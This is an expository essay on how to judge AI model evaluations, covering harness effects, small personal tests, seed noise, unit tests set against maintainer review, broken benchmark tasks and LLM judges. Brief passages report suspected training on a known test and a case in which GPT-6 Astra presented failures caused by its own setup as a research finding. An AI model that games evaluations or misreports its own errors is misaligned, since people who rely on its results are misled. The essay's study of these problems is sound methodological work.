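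Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. They also found that the harness had little effect for two of the models. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Across all these runs, the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in results, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could not have raised their scores much.

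In February, METR (2026) compared its usual harnesses with the products that programmers use. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the agent acts and looks at the result. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's Triframe harness, which has the model propose several actions at each step and takes the highest-rated one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%.

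Neither difference was significant, but METR's confidence intervals are wide, so the test can't rule out a moderate advantage either way. Too small a token budget probably doesn't explain Claude Code's result, because quadrupling the budget barely changed the time horizon. METR suggests that the products do no better because their makers designed them to work with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, even though there was no user to reply.

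The result surprised some programmers. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, argued that METR was underestimating AI by leaving out Claude Code and Codex. Its writers added a correction after a reader pointed them to METR's tests of these tools.

Harnesses may matter less as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across six harnesses, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for the much stronger Opus 4 and 4.5 across three. The smaller number of harnesses would by itself tend to make the second range narrower.

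A badly connected harness can still greatly lower a score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the AI company Z.ai raised Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.4% to 57.9% just by repairing the environments. One repair was to install a missing system utility because Claude Code crashed without it.

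### Measuring a model and measuring a system

An agent's score measures a whole system, including the model, its harness, the machine and the limits, though people often read it as a property of the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Both scores can be correct. Gupta and colleagues got 54.6% with a harness they use for many model families, so most of the gap may come from weaknesses in the standardised harness rather than anything special about Claude Code.

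The right design depends on which of the two the evaluator wants to measure. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading product for finding out what the best current systems can do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing models in several harnesses and reporting how far the conclusions change. On a scale where 1 means different harnesses rank the models alike, it estimates 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks. Both estimates are uncertain, and the second could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. Variation between harnesses is not an error for someone who has already chosen a harness and wants to know how well it works.

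### What a home workstation can stand for

If the author with the 20 tasks wants to know which model to use for similar work on the same workstation, that workstation is the right place to test. If a model keeps installing libraries that don't fit into memory, the author will have that problem at work too, so the score should reflect it.

The same score is a poor guide to what the models can do on other setups. Alibaba Cloud's published Terminal-Bench 2.0 score for its model Qwen3.6-Plus is an average of five runs in which the agent had three hours, 32 processors and 48 GB of memory. Few home computers could match that hardware. Storage can also be a problem. The full SWE-bench Verified benchmark needs about 280 GB for its containers, according to its Inspect Evals page.

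Speed matters most when the model runs on the workstation. With a one-hour limit, a local copy running at 30 tokens a second can write 108,000 tokens, while a hosted copy running at 90 tokens a second can write 324,000. The local copy may therefore fail long tasks that the hosted copy finishes, even if the two would give identical answers without the limit. The harness also affects speed. When Liu and Han ran the Qwen models on their own hardware, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code, so they generally gave it twice the time limit of the other two harnesses.

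The author can separate some of these effects by recording why each run ended: a wrong answer, a timeout, a lack of memory or a container that never started. Suppose that three of B's nine failures were timeouts after 30 minutes. If B had solved all three with more time, it would have tied with A at 14. Someone who would never wait longer than 30 minutes should still count the timeouts as failures. But they are very weak evidence that B is the less capable model, and even weaker evidence that B cannot do those tasks.

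To find out whether the time limit explains model A's lead over model B, the author could repeat the evaluation with a limit of several hours. Both models should attempt all 20 tasks again, because rerunning only B's failures could raise B's score but never lower it. If the timeouts disappear and A still leads, the time limit probably wasn't the cause.

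## Tests published by individual authors

People who test models at home can rarely run ten seeds, try a second inference engine or repeat a test with longer time limits. They tend to publish much smaller tests, often on the day a model comes out. Whether such a test is adequate evidence depends mostly on what its author claims.

### A laptop model against a hosted one

Since October 2024, Willison has asked new models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a model that produces only text can draw one. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) explained that he chose the prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such file existed for models to train on.

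Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on the same morning in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop*, ran a quantised 21 GB copy of the Qwen model on a MacBook Pro and compared its drawing with one from Opus, grading both himself. Qwen drew the bicycle frame in the right shape. Opus got the frame wrong, then got it wrong in a different way on a second try at its maximum thinking level. The result made Willison slightly suspicious that Alibaba had trained for his test, so he gave both models a prompt he had kept secret, a flamingo riding a unicycle. He preferred Qwen's drawing again.

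The test used two prompts and produced five drawings. If the models were equally good and Willison's preference came down to luck, Qwen, the laptop model, would win both rounds one time in four. Willison calls the test a joke and concludes only that Qwen is the better choice for drawing a pelican on a bicycle. He very much doubts that it is more useful than Opus in general. Until then, the models that drew better pelicans had mostly been the more useful ones, and he thought this result broke that connection.

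Later evidence is more relevant to Willison's suspicion than to his ranking. In July, for *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and had seven models from different developers draw each one three times. Neither of Willison's two models was among the seven. The 1,008 drawings cost about $80. Another language model rated each drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well they fitted together.

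Pelicans on bicycles came 42nd out of 48, but pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw. Castillo therefore used a regression to adjust for the difficulty of each combination and estimate whether each developer's model did unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles or on the exact combination. Of these 21 estimates, only the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles had a p-value below 0.05. Castillo points out that 21 tests at that threshold produce about one false positive on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 66%.

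The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that anyone trained a model specifically to draw the pelican. It could still have missed a modest boost from such training, because the confidence intervals extended about 0.6 rating points either way. It also could not detect training on drawings in general, which would raise all of a model's scores together.

### One six-hour run on a Napoleonic cipher

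Carter Church, an AI engineer at the security company SentinelOne, had no experience with historical ciphers when he gave GPT-6 Astra a scan of an encrypted letter from 1809. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, he supplied only that image and one prompt, and the model finished deciphering the letter six hours later. The letter told Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, where French and allied troops stood shortly before Austria attacked.

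A Chinese account, DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026), describes how Astra deciphered Napoleon's letter. Astra cut the scan into lines and transcribed about 1,300 units, which used 155 different symbols. Common letters had several symbols each, which hides the letter frequencies that codebreakers usually rely on. The French researcher Daniel Tant had already worked out 33 letter values, enough to read about a third of the units. Starting from these, Astra wrote a program that tried values for the other symbols and favoured those that made the text look more like 19th-century French. It found that 29 of the symbols stood for whole words.

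A single run on one task is nearly useless for estimating a success rate, because the Wilson interval for one success in one attempt runs from 21% to 100%. The run can still show that Astra can decode such a letter, provided the solution is right and the model worked it out.

Strong evidence supports the solution. Each symbol appears about eight times on average, so a wrong value would usually spoil the text in several places. The troop positions match, almost item by item, an order in which Napoleon told his viceroy in Italy to send Marmont this information in cipher. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked the solution and marked the letter as solved. Church also published the transcription, the key and the programs so others can repeat the work. Rare symbols have fewer checks, and a few words could still be wrong.

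The match with Napoleon's order also raises the possibility of a leak. The order has been in print since 1865, so it may have been in Astra's training data and could have indicated roughly what the letter should contain. Church reran the solver without Marmont's memoirs and other Napoleonic texts in its sample of French, and the main content came out the same, but this didn't remove anything Astra had learned from those texts in training. Better evidence against a leak is a phrase in the decoded letter about a gathering of "canailles", or rabble. The printed order has an ellipsis in that place, so Astra can't have copied the phrase from it.

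Part of the answer, Tant's 33 letter values, came from people. Church's run therefore shows that Astra can finish a partly solved cipher from a poor scan, which is a narrower claim than "one prompt and one image" suggests. The six hours also exclude the evenings Church spent checking and documenting the result.

Tomokiyo's list gives a better rough idea of how often such attempts succeed than the letter does. He told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on it since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026). He compiled the list without regard to what AI could solve, so it provides a denominator, unlike a single success. It doesn't give a success rate per attempt, because nobody counted how often people tried and gave up.

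Other solutions have weaker support. Astra also produced a reading of a 1918 German radio message, using a key that historians had already published. DeepTech reports that this reading is disputed because the dates of the key and the message don't quite match and nobody has independently reproduced the result.

### Failures that later disappeared

On 15 September, three days before Church published his record of the work, the researcher Daniel Bourdeau tried the same letter and stopped because he couldn't find a full transcription. The French academic site Persée had the scan online all along. His attempt is therefore not evidence that the cipher was too hard.

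Geby Jaff of Vals AI, a company that tests models, spent months trying to get models to solve an important unsolved cipher without getting a verified solution. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.1 then chose a puzzle of 64 numbers by the 17th-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart and solved it in 44 minutes. Urquhart printed the numbers in two lines of 32, after a list of 32 petitions. Each number gives the position of a word in the matching petition, and the first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II.

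A comment under Schneier's *claude fable solves a historical cipher* (2026) repeats an unsourced claim from Wikipedia that the cipher does not appear in that place in the original 1653 book. Jaff used an 1834 edition. Even if the claim is true, it wouldn't explain how a rule with almost no adjustable parts produces 64 letters of sensible verse. With a similar rule, the model also decoded all but nine letters of a longer Urquhart cipher.

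Fable succeeded after months of failure by weaker models, but the clue was simple, and Jaff thinks other models might have found it too. He credits Fable with picking a target that was easier than it looked. The earlier failures therefore show little about how those models would have done on this puzzle. Fable's success also shows little about how it would do on ciphers it had not chosen itself.

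General rules based on failures are especially fragile. The forum post *Qwen 3.6 35B A3B did the agentic spec workflow 13 models couldn't* is by the developer of a tool in which agents write software requirements. After earlier models failed, the developer had concluded that, regardless of size, "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token, beat mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Then a mixture-of-experts model completed the same kind of workflow.

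The developer now suspects that the software kit connecting the model to the tool matters more than the model. Three Claude models of different sizes all wrote between 196 and 203 requirements, which the developer attributes to a to-do list built into Anthropic's kit. That explanation is also based on only a handful of runs, and testing it would require giving the other models the same to-do list.

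### Grading with the names showing

Willison knew which model had made each drawing, and his reasons for picking a winner changed between rounds. He chose Qwen's pelican because its bicycle had the correct frame. In the flamingo round, the spokes on Qwen's unicycle were too long, but he described Opus's flamingo as competent but slightly dull and chose Qwen's for its charisma, and partly for a funny comment in the picture's code. Opus might have won that round if he had judged it on accuracy too.

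The same drift can decide a serious comparison, even one that uses unit tests. Suppose the author with the 20 coding tasks expects A to win. A's six failures look odd, so the author investigates, finds two faulty tests and changes both results to passes. B's nine failures look normal, so the author doesn't check them. A's lead grows from three tasks to five, even though both corrections were justified.

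To prevent this, the author can write down the grading rules before the first run and have a script replace the models' names with random codes. Any correction to a test then applies to both models, and the author looks up the codes only after settling the scores. This takes perhaps an hour. It doesn't help if the author recognises a model by its style, which may well happen after months of using both.

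### The best of ten models

An author who tests many models and writes about the most impressive one has a different problem. Suppose ten models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the author runs all of them on 20 tasks. The table gives the chance of reaching various scores:

| Score out of 20 | A given model scores at least this | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13% | 76% |
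| 14 | 6% | 45% |
| 15 | 2% | 19% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 17 | 0.1% | 1% |

Each model has a 5.8% chance of scoring 14 or more, so the chance that none of the ten does is 0.942¹⁰, or 55%. In the other 45% of cases, the author can write about a model that scored 70% or better, although it is no better than the rest. This calculation treats the ten scores as independent. If the same tasks are easy for every model, the scores are correlated, and the chance that at least one model reaches 70% is lower.

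A single score of 14 passes out of 20 is about five times as likely if the model's true pass rate is 70% as it is if the rate is 50%. But if 14 is the highest of ten models' scores, it is almost no evidence that one of them has a true rate of 70%. The top score is exactly 14 about 26% of the time when all ten models have a true rate of 50%, and about 25% of the time when one has a rate of 70% and the other nine have 50%.

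Publishing all ten scores would let readers make the correction themselves. The author could also run the winner again on 20 new tasks. If its true rate is 50%, it will probably score about 10 and has a 6% chance of reaching 14 a second time.

Rerunning a test causes the same problem when the author stops at a good score. A model with a true rate of 50% has a 16% chance of scoring 14 or more out of 20 in at least one of three full runs. Selection also happens when no author does anything wrong. If ten people each test a different model and only the one with a surprising score posts it, readers see the same 14 out of 20.

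Selective reporting does much less to weaken the claim that a model can do something at all. Church could have failed on 50 other ciphers without mentioning them, and the letter to Marmont would be just as readable. Readers would be wrong only if they inferred that Astra usually succeeds.

### A project that measured its own noise

Training a model adds another source of chance to its test results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, at the Athens company Sophea AI, fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026). The models' accuracy on a 1,000-question test barely changed. The researchers blamed the training data for several weeks and built five more datasets.

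Eventually they retrained one configuration, changing only the training seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. Three seeds gave scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between data sets and training schedules that they had been interpreting, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. One of their ideas was to select the training examples with the best-structured reasoning, but in a later comparison those examples gave 69.5% and an equal number of randomly chosen examples gave 69.0%.

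For a claim about a training method, the sample size is the number of models trained with it, regardless of how many questions each model answers. Running one finished model ten times would not show how much results vary between training runs, because all ten runs would share one round of training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that confirming their largest difference, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per method, and that confirming a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

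Three seeds are too few to measure the noise well. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Some of the spread may also come from answer format. In the run that scored 68.7%, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs.

Larger effects held up. The original Qwen model reasoned in Greek on none of the 1,000 questions, while the fine-tuned models did so about 98% of the time, regardless of the seed. A 6.9-point accuracy difference also held up because it came from 15 separately trained models, even though it is smaller than the 7.7-point range.

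The two researchers also corrected an error that a reviewer might miss. In an earlier draft, they reported that their Qwen model had improved from 63.2% to 75.8% on commonsense questions, but the 63.2% was the score of a different company's model. The Qwen model had dropped 6.6 points from its own starting score.

### What one person can do well

The main advantage of a personal test is that its tasks can be kept private. Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by collecting text from the web. The pelican test has long been well known, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers*, spotted a pelican in OpenAI's launch video. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, joked that he hopes to trick several companies into cheating until he gets a really good drawing. He could use his secret flamingo prompt as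 a private test only once, because he published it with the results. Three months later it was among Castillo's 48.

An author with 20 tasks from real work can publish the scores and a few sample tasks and keep the rest private for testing the next model. Other people then can't check the hidden tasks for mistakes. Testing a hosted model also sends all the prompts to the provider, whose terms determine whether it may train on them.

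With a small test, the author can also look at every output. Castillo noticed that models often treated "plane" as a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it. The software that listed each picture's contents found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane pictures. From the ratings alone, he might have concluded that aircraft are hard for models to draw, when the problem was his ambiguous prompt.

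Knowledge of the subject matters just as much. Church could see that the decoded letter was coherent French, but he asked Tomokiyo, who knew the cipher's history, to verify it. Someone who tests a model on their own codebase has similar knowledge and can spot a fix that passes the tests but will cause problems later.

Individual authors can also publish results quickly. Willison (2026) had GPT-6 Astra draw pelicans at five reasoning levels on the afternoon he got access to it, and set the drawings beside those from three older models, with the token counts and prices. He found the grid surprisingly useful, and a buyer could use it that same day to see what extra reasoning costs. If a model does badly in such a test, the model's developer can't decide whether the result is published. Individual authors can have their own interests, though, so the developer with the requirements tool was right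 to disclose that it was his own product.

### Small samples in psychology

Psychologists have had a similar argument about sample size. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small Is Beautiful*, defended experiments with few participants, which are common in vision research. Each person completes hundreds or thousands of trials, so the experimenter can measure an effect precisely in that person, and each additional participant repeats the whole experiment. They argued that recruiting more people does not fix poor measurement or weak theory. In their simulations of response-time experiments, testing a few participants over many trials had more statistical power than averaging over a large group.

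Some of this applies to AI. An author who wants to know how well A works doesn't need to test a sample of other models, and careful measurement of one model can be more useful than a careless ranking of 30. But those experiments have few people and many trials per person, whereas the author comparing A and B has only two models and 20 trials for each.

The trials also differ, because a vision researcher can show the same pattern a thousand times at a chosen contrast, while coding tasks vary in ways nobody has measured. A thousand runs of one coding task give a precise answer about that task only. Human visual systems are much alike, so an effect that appears in each of three people probably appears in most people. Running A on three computers does not add participants, because it tests one model three times, and the next version of A may behave differently.

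Castillo's grid comes closer to the psychologists' method than most personal tests do. He varied the animal and the vehicle separately, so he could compare each drawing of a pelican on a bicycle with the result expected from the same model's other drawings of pelicans and bicycles.

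## Studies that compare automated scores with expert judgement

Running an evaluation ten times, or on a second machine, does not correct for a faulty automated grader, because the same tests grade every run. Finding grading errors requires a subject expert to judge work that the grader has already scored.

### Fifteen pull requests and no merges

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares automated scores with expert judgement on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human developers had already completed all 18 tasks, taking 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks in a simple harness and submitted its work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or send back.

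METR scored the agent with the original developers' tests, which the agent never saw. It passed 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready for a maintainer to merge without substantial further work.

The researchers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Failed the hidden tests (11) | Passed the hidden tests (4) |
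|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these problems, so each would still have had at least two if new tests had not been required. One of the four submissions that passed the hidden tests had a fault in its core functionality that the tests missed.

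METR estimated that repairing a submission would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. It calls these estimates very rough. If they are about right, a submission that nobody would merge could still save a developer time.

Only four of the 15 submissions had passed their tests, so the finding that none of those four was good enough to merge is weak evidence of how often passing code can be merged. By the same calculation as for zero successes in 20 tasks, zero out of four is consistent with a true merge rate of up to 53% (a one-sided 95% bound).

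METR lists several reasons for caution. Both projects are mature and have high standards for documentation and testing, so a smaller project might have accepted some of the same code. METR chose issues that came with good tests, and such issues may be more clearly specified than most. It also spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions. A further weakness is that METR's own researchers did the reviewing and knew that an AI had written the code. They did not review any human work for comparison, so their rejections may partly reflect how strict they were.

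### 296 changes and a human baseline

METR addressed most of these weaknesses in a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

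The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. On average, they rated those changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ. Without this baseline, readers would have blamed the AI models for every rejection of their work, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

Before this adjustment, the models' average score was 35 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. After it, the gap was 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their work on 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR reports that maintainers would merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

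The standard error leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR treats the 68% as exact, but it comes from 32 acceptances out of 47, with a Wilson interval of 54% to 80%. Using the ends of that interval would give a gap of 15 or 29 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. If maintainers recognised some of the human changes from their projects' history, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap too large.

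The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, so the study can't show whether pytest's larger gap comes from the project's standards or from a stricter reviewer. Treating the three projects as a sample of all projects gives a standard error of nearly 8 points for the average gap. The study is good evidence of a sizeable gap on these projects, but it gives only a rough idea of the gap elsewhere.

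METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a change after the maintainers comment on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. All five models are now over a year old.

### What the small study got right

METR's August study was right that unit tests overstate how much of an agent's work is ready to use, and it did not need many tasks to show this. Unit tests check how code behaves, so they cannot detect missing documentation or code that is hard to maintain. A single submission that passes the tests but has those faults proves that passing code isn't always ready to use, and METR had four that passed but weren't fit to merge. By reading them closely, METR also learned what was wrong with them, which a larger pass/fail count would not have shown.

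The August study was too small to establish how large the overstatement was. In March, the maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, before any adjustment. If that were the true acceptance rate, all four submissions in the August study would be rejected about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). A reader who estimated the rate as zero because none of the four was accepted could therefore have been badly wrong.

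The tasks in the two studies differed greatly in length, so the March study doesn't show that the true merge rate in August was 39%. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average in the March sample and over 500 in the August one. A long change gives a reviewer more to object to, so the merge rate in August may have been close to zero. The August reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault, while METR told the March maintainers to ignore them. Neither study varied the length of the tasks while keeping everything else the same.

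Showing that the merge rate for long tasks is below 5% would take 59 submissions in a row that passed the tests but were not fit to merge. At a 38% pass rate, the agent would need about 155 attempts to produce 59 passing submissions.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

Good work can also fail tests. In its March study, METR assumed that maintainers would never merge a change that had failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes for 27 tasks and found a valid solution for only one task. The check was small, and METR had not chosen the changes at random. Even for a random sample, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for one task in 27 extends to 19%.

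Other benchmarks have many more faults. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks based on the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its original codebase, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The 49-task difference shows that experts can disagree about whether a task is broken, as well as about whether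 a solution is good.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types:

- tests that insist on details the prompt never mentioned
- prompts that leave out requirements the tests check
- prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete solutions pass.

Only the last type inflates scores, while the others make good solutions fail. Yet if 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% of the benchmark must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have written incomplete solutions that the tests accepted, guessed the hidden requirements correctly, or remembered the original code from training.

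The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The engineers could also consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, so their judgements were not fully independent of it.

If 30% of the 20 tasks in the invented evaluation were broken, that would be six tasks, probably including about two of the seven on which A and B differed. The real number is probably lower, because SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from project histories, where the tests were written to check one particular change. Someone who writes tests for a familiar codebase can allow for other solutions.

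### How grading errors change a comparison

Suppose a model produces acceptable work on a share q of the tasks. The grader passes a share s of the acceptable work and a share f of the unacceptable work. The observed pass rate is then

observed rate = qs + (1 − q)f

METR's March averages give a rough estimate of f. METR assumes that the tests pass all acceptable work, which sets s to 1. If maintainers would have merged 33% of the models' work and the tests passed 58%, then the tests passed about 36% of the unacceptable work. With these values, A's score of 70% corresponds to acceptable work on 53% of the tasks, and B's 55% corresponds to 30%.

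This correction increases A's lead from 15 points to 23. If a grader makes errors at the same rates for both models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by s − f, here 0.64. Detecting a given true difference therefore takes about two and a half times as many tasks, because the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the measured difference.

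But the grader may make different errors with each model. Suppose it passes all acceptable work, but also half of model A's unacceptable work and a quarter of model B's. Scores of 70% for A and 55% for B would then mean that both models did acceptable work on 40% of the tasks. Adding more tasks would make A's 15-point lead look more certain without correcting the grader's errors.

The March study contains signs of such a difference. METR found GPT-5 much weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. GPT-5 had a slightly longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4 when success was measured by the tests (39 minutes to 35), but its horizon was half as long when maintainers judged success (2 minutes to 4). These horizons are rough, because few SWE-bench tasks are that short or that long, but they show how a ranking based on tests could reverse when maintainers judge the work.

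Models A and B produced only 25 passing solutions between them, so the author can have a colleague review them all without knowing which model wrote which. If the tasks are old bugs, the author can also mix in the human fixes. A colleague who rejects a third of the human fixes is probably rejecting some good AI work too. The 15 failures are also worth checking, in case a valid solution failed the tests.

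### Language models as judges

Evaluators commonly check a language model's grading by having it grade the same work again. Consistent grades show that chance has little effect on the grading, but experts might still give quite different grades.

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent AI judges' scores were across repeated runs and how closely they matched expert ratings. AI models played both counsellor and client in 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Eight to ten of 15 counselling experts rated each session from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on four specific skills, including empathy. Four AI judges then rated every session three times.

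The judges' consistency ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the judge and the skill, on a scale where 1 means that repeated ratings differ only because the sessions differ. All four judges rated overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts did. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 5 out of 5 in all 18 of its ratings of one group of sessions, which the experts had rated 3.25 on average. Kiuchi and colleagues found that the judges often rewarded a respectful tone and quick progress towards a plan, where the experts saw premature advice and little emotional depth.

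A judge that is equally generous to everyone can still rank two systems correctly. Kiuchi and colleagues' results allow a test of this, because the same counsellor model, GPT-4-turbo, conducted six sessions with a minimal prompt and six with a structured one. The average ratings for overall quality were:

| Rater | Minimal prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
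| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 preferred the minimal ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from those two judges' ratings would not correct the order. On the specific skills of empathy, partnership and encouraging the client to talk about change, however, all four judges put the structured sessions ahead, as the experts had. Evaluators may therefore get more useful results by asking a judge several narrow questions than by asking for an overall grade.

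The experts are not a perfect standard either. They had no joint training in how to use the scales, and individual experts agreed only weakly. The reliability of one expert's ratings, r, was between 0.20 and 0.26 for overall quality and three of the skills. The standard formula for the average of k raters is

reliability of the average = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0.23, the average of nine experts has a reliability of about 0.73, which is enough to reveal large errors by an AI judge. For the fourth skill, responding to a client's resistance, r was only 0.03, so the nine-expert average has a reliability of about 0.22. The simulated clients rarely resisted, which left the experts little to rate. The AI judges' high scores for that skill are therefore hard to interpret.

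A judge's grades can also depend on what it is shown besides the answer. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a system of five AI agents that answers questions about Korean policy reports. When they hid the system's record of its own fact-checking from the AI judge, some grades changed although the answers were identical. On a scale from 0 to 2, the agents' lead in correctness over a simpler system was 0.06 when the judge was shown such records and −0.01 when it was shown only the answers. The answers-only comparison also used a different server and gave the judge different source material, so the records may not explain the whole change.

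Neither difference in correctness was distinguishable from zero, but the agents' answers were more complete by 0.23 points (95% interval 0.12 to 0.34). People who rated one run of answers without knowing which system had written them also found the agents' answers more complete. The judge was therefore reliable enough to detect a clear difference but not a very small one.

### Two models that tie on a benchmark index

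Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on it. Hong's November test used tasks from Epoch AI's own work, with the results graded by hand. Astra averaged 65% on that test, and Fable scored 17 points higher.

Each percentage is the share of requirements met. Hong and colleagues explained for the October round that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment with too low a limit on output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. One such mistake can make a research report worthless, even if it meets most of the other requirements.

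Whether the 17-point gap is more than chance depends on how much it varied from task to task. If the November round had 11 tasks, as October's did, the 95% interval for the gap would exclude zero only if the differences on individual tasks had a standard deviation below about 25 points. It could easily be higher, because the tasks range from graphic design to data analysis, and a model could well be 50 points ahead on one task and 10 behind on the next. The October tasks also came from only five areas of work, as Mantell and Stewart describe, so they may amount to fewer than 11 independent tasks.

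The previous versions of the two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had tied at 65% in October. Either Fable improved a great deal at this work between versions or chance widened the gap. Repeated runs of both models would help show which explanation is right, though only for these tasks.

Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that the benchmarks' automated graders were wrong about the two models. METR scored the same submissions in two ways, so any difference had to come from the grading. But Epoch AI's hand-graded test and its index differ in their tasks as well as their graders. One model could be better at the hand-graded tasks and the other at mathematics, even if every grader was right.

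Models with similar index scores can still differ by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record in mathematics. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering.

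The 17-point gap is therefore a reason for Epoch AI to try Fable 5.2 first for its own work. Other research organisations with similar tasks could also give the gap some weight, but it is poor evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better model in general.

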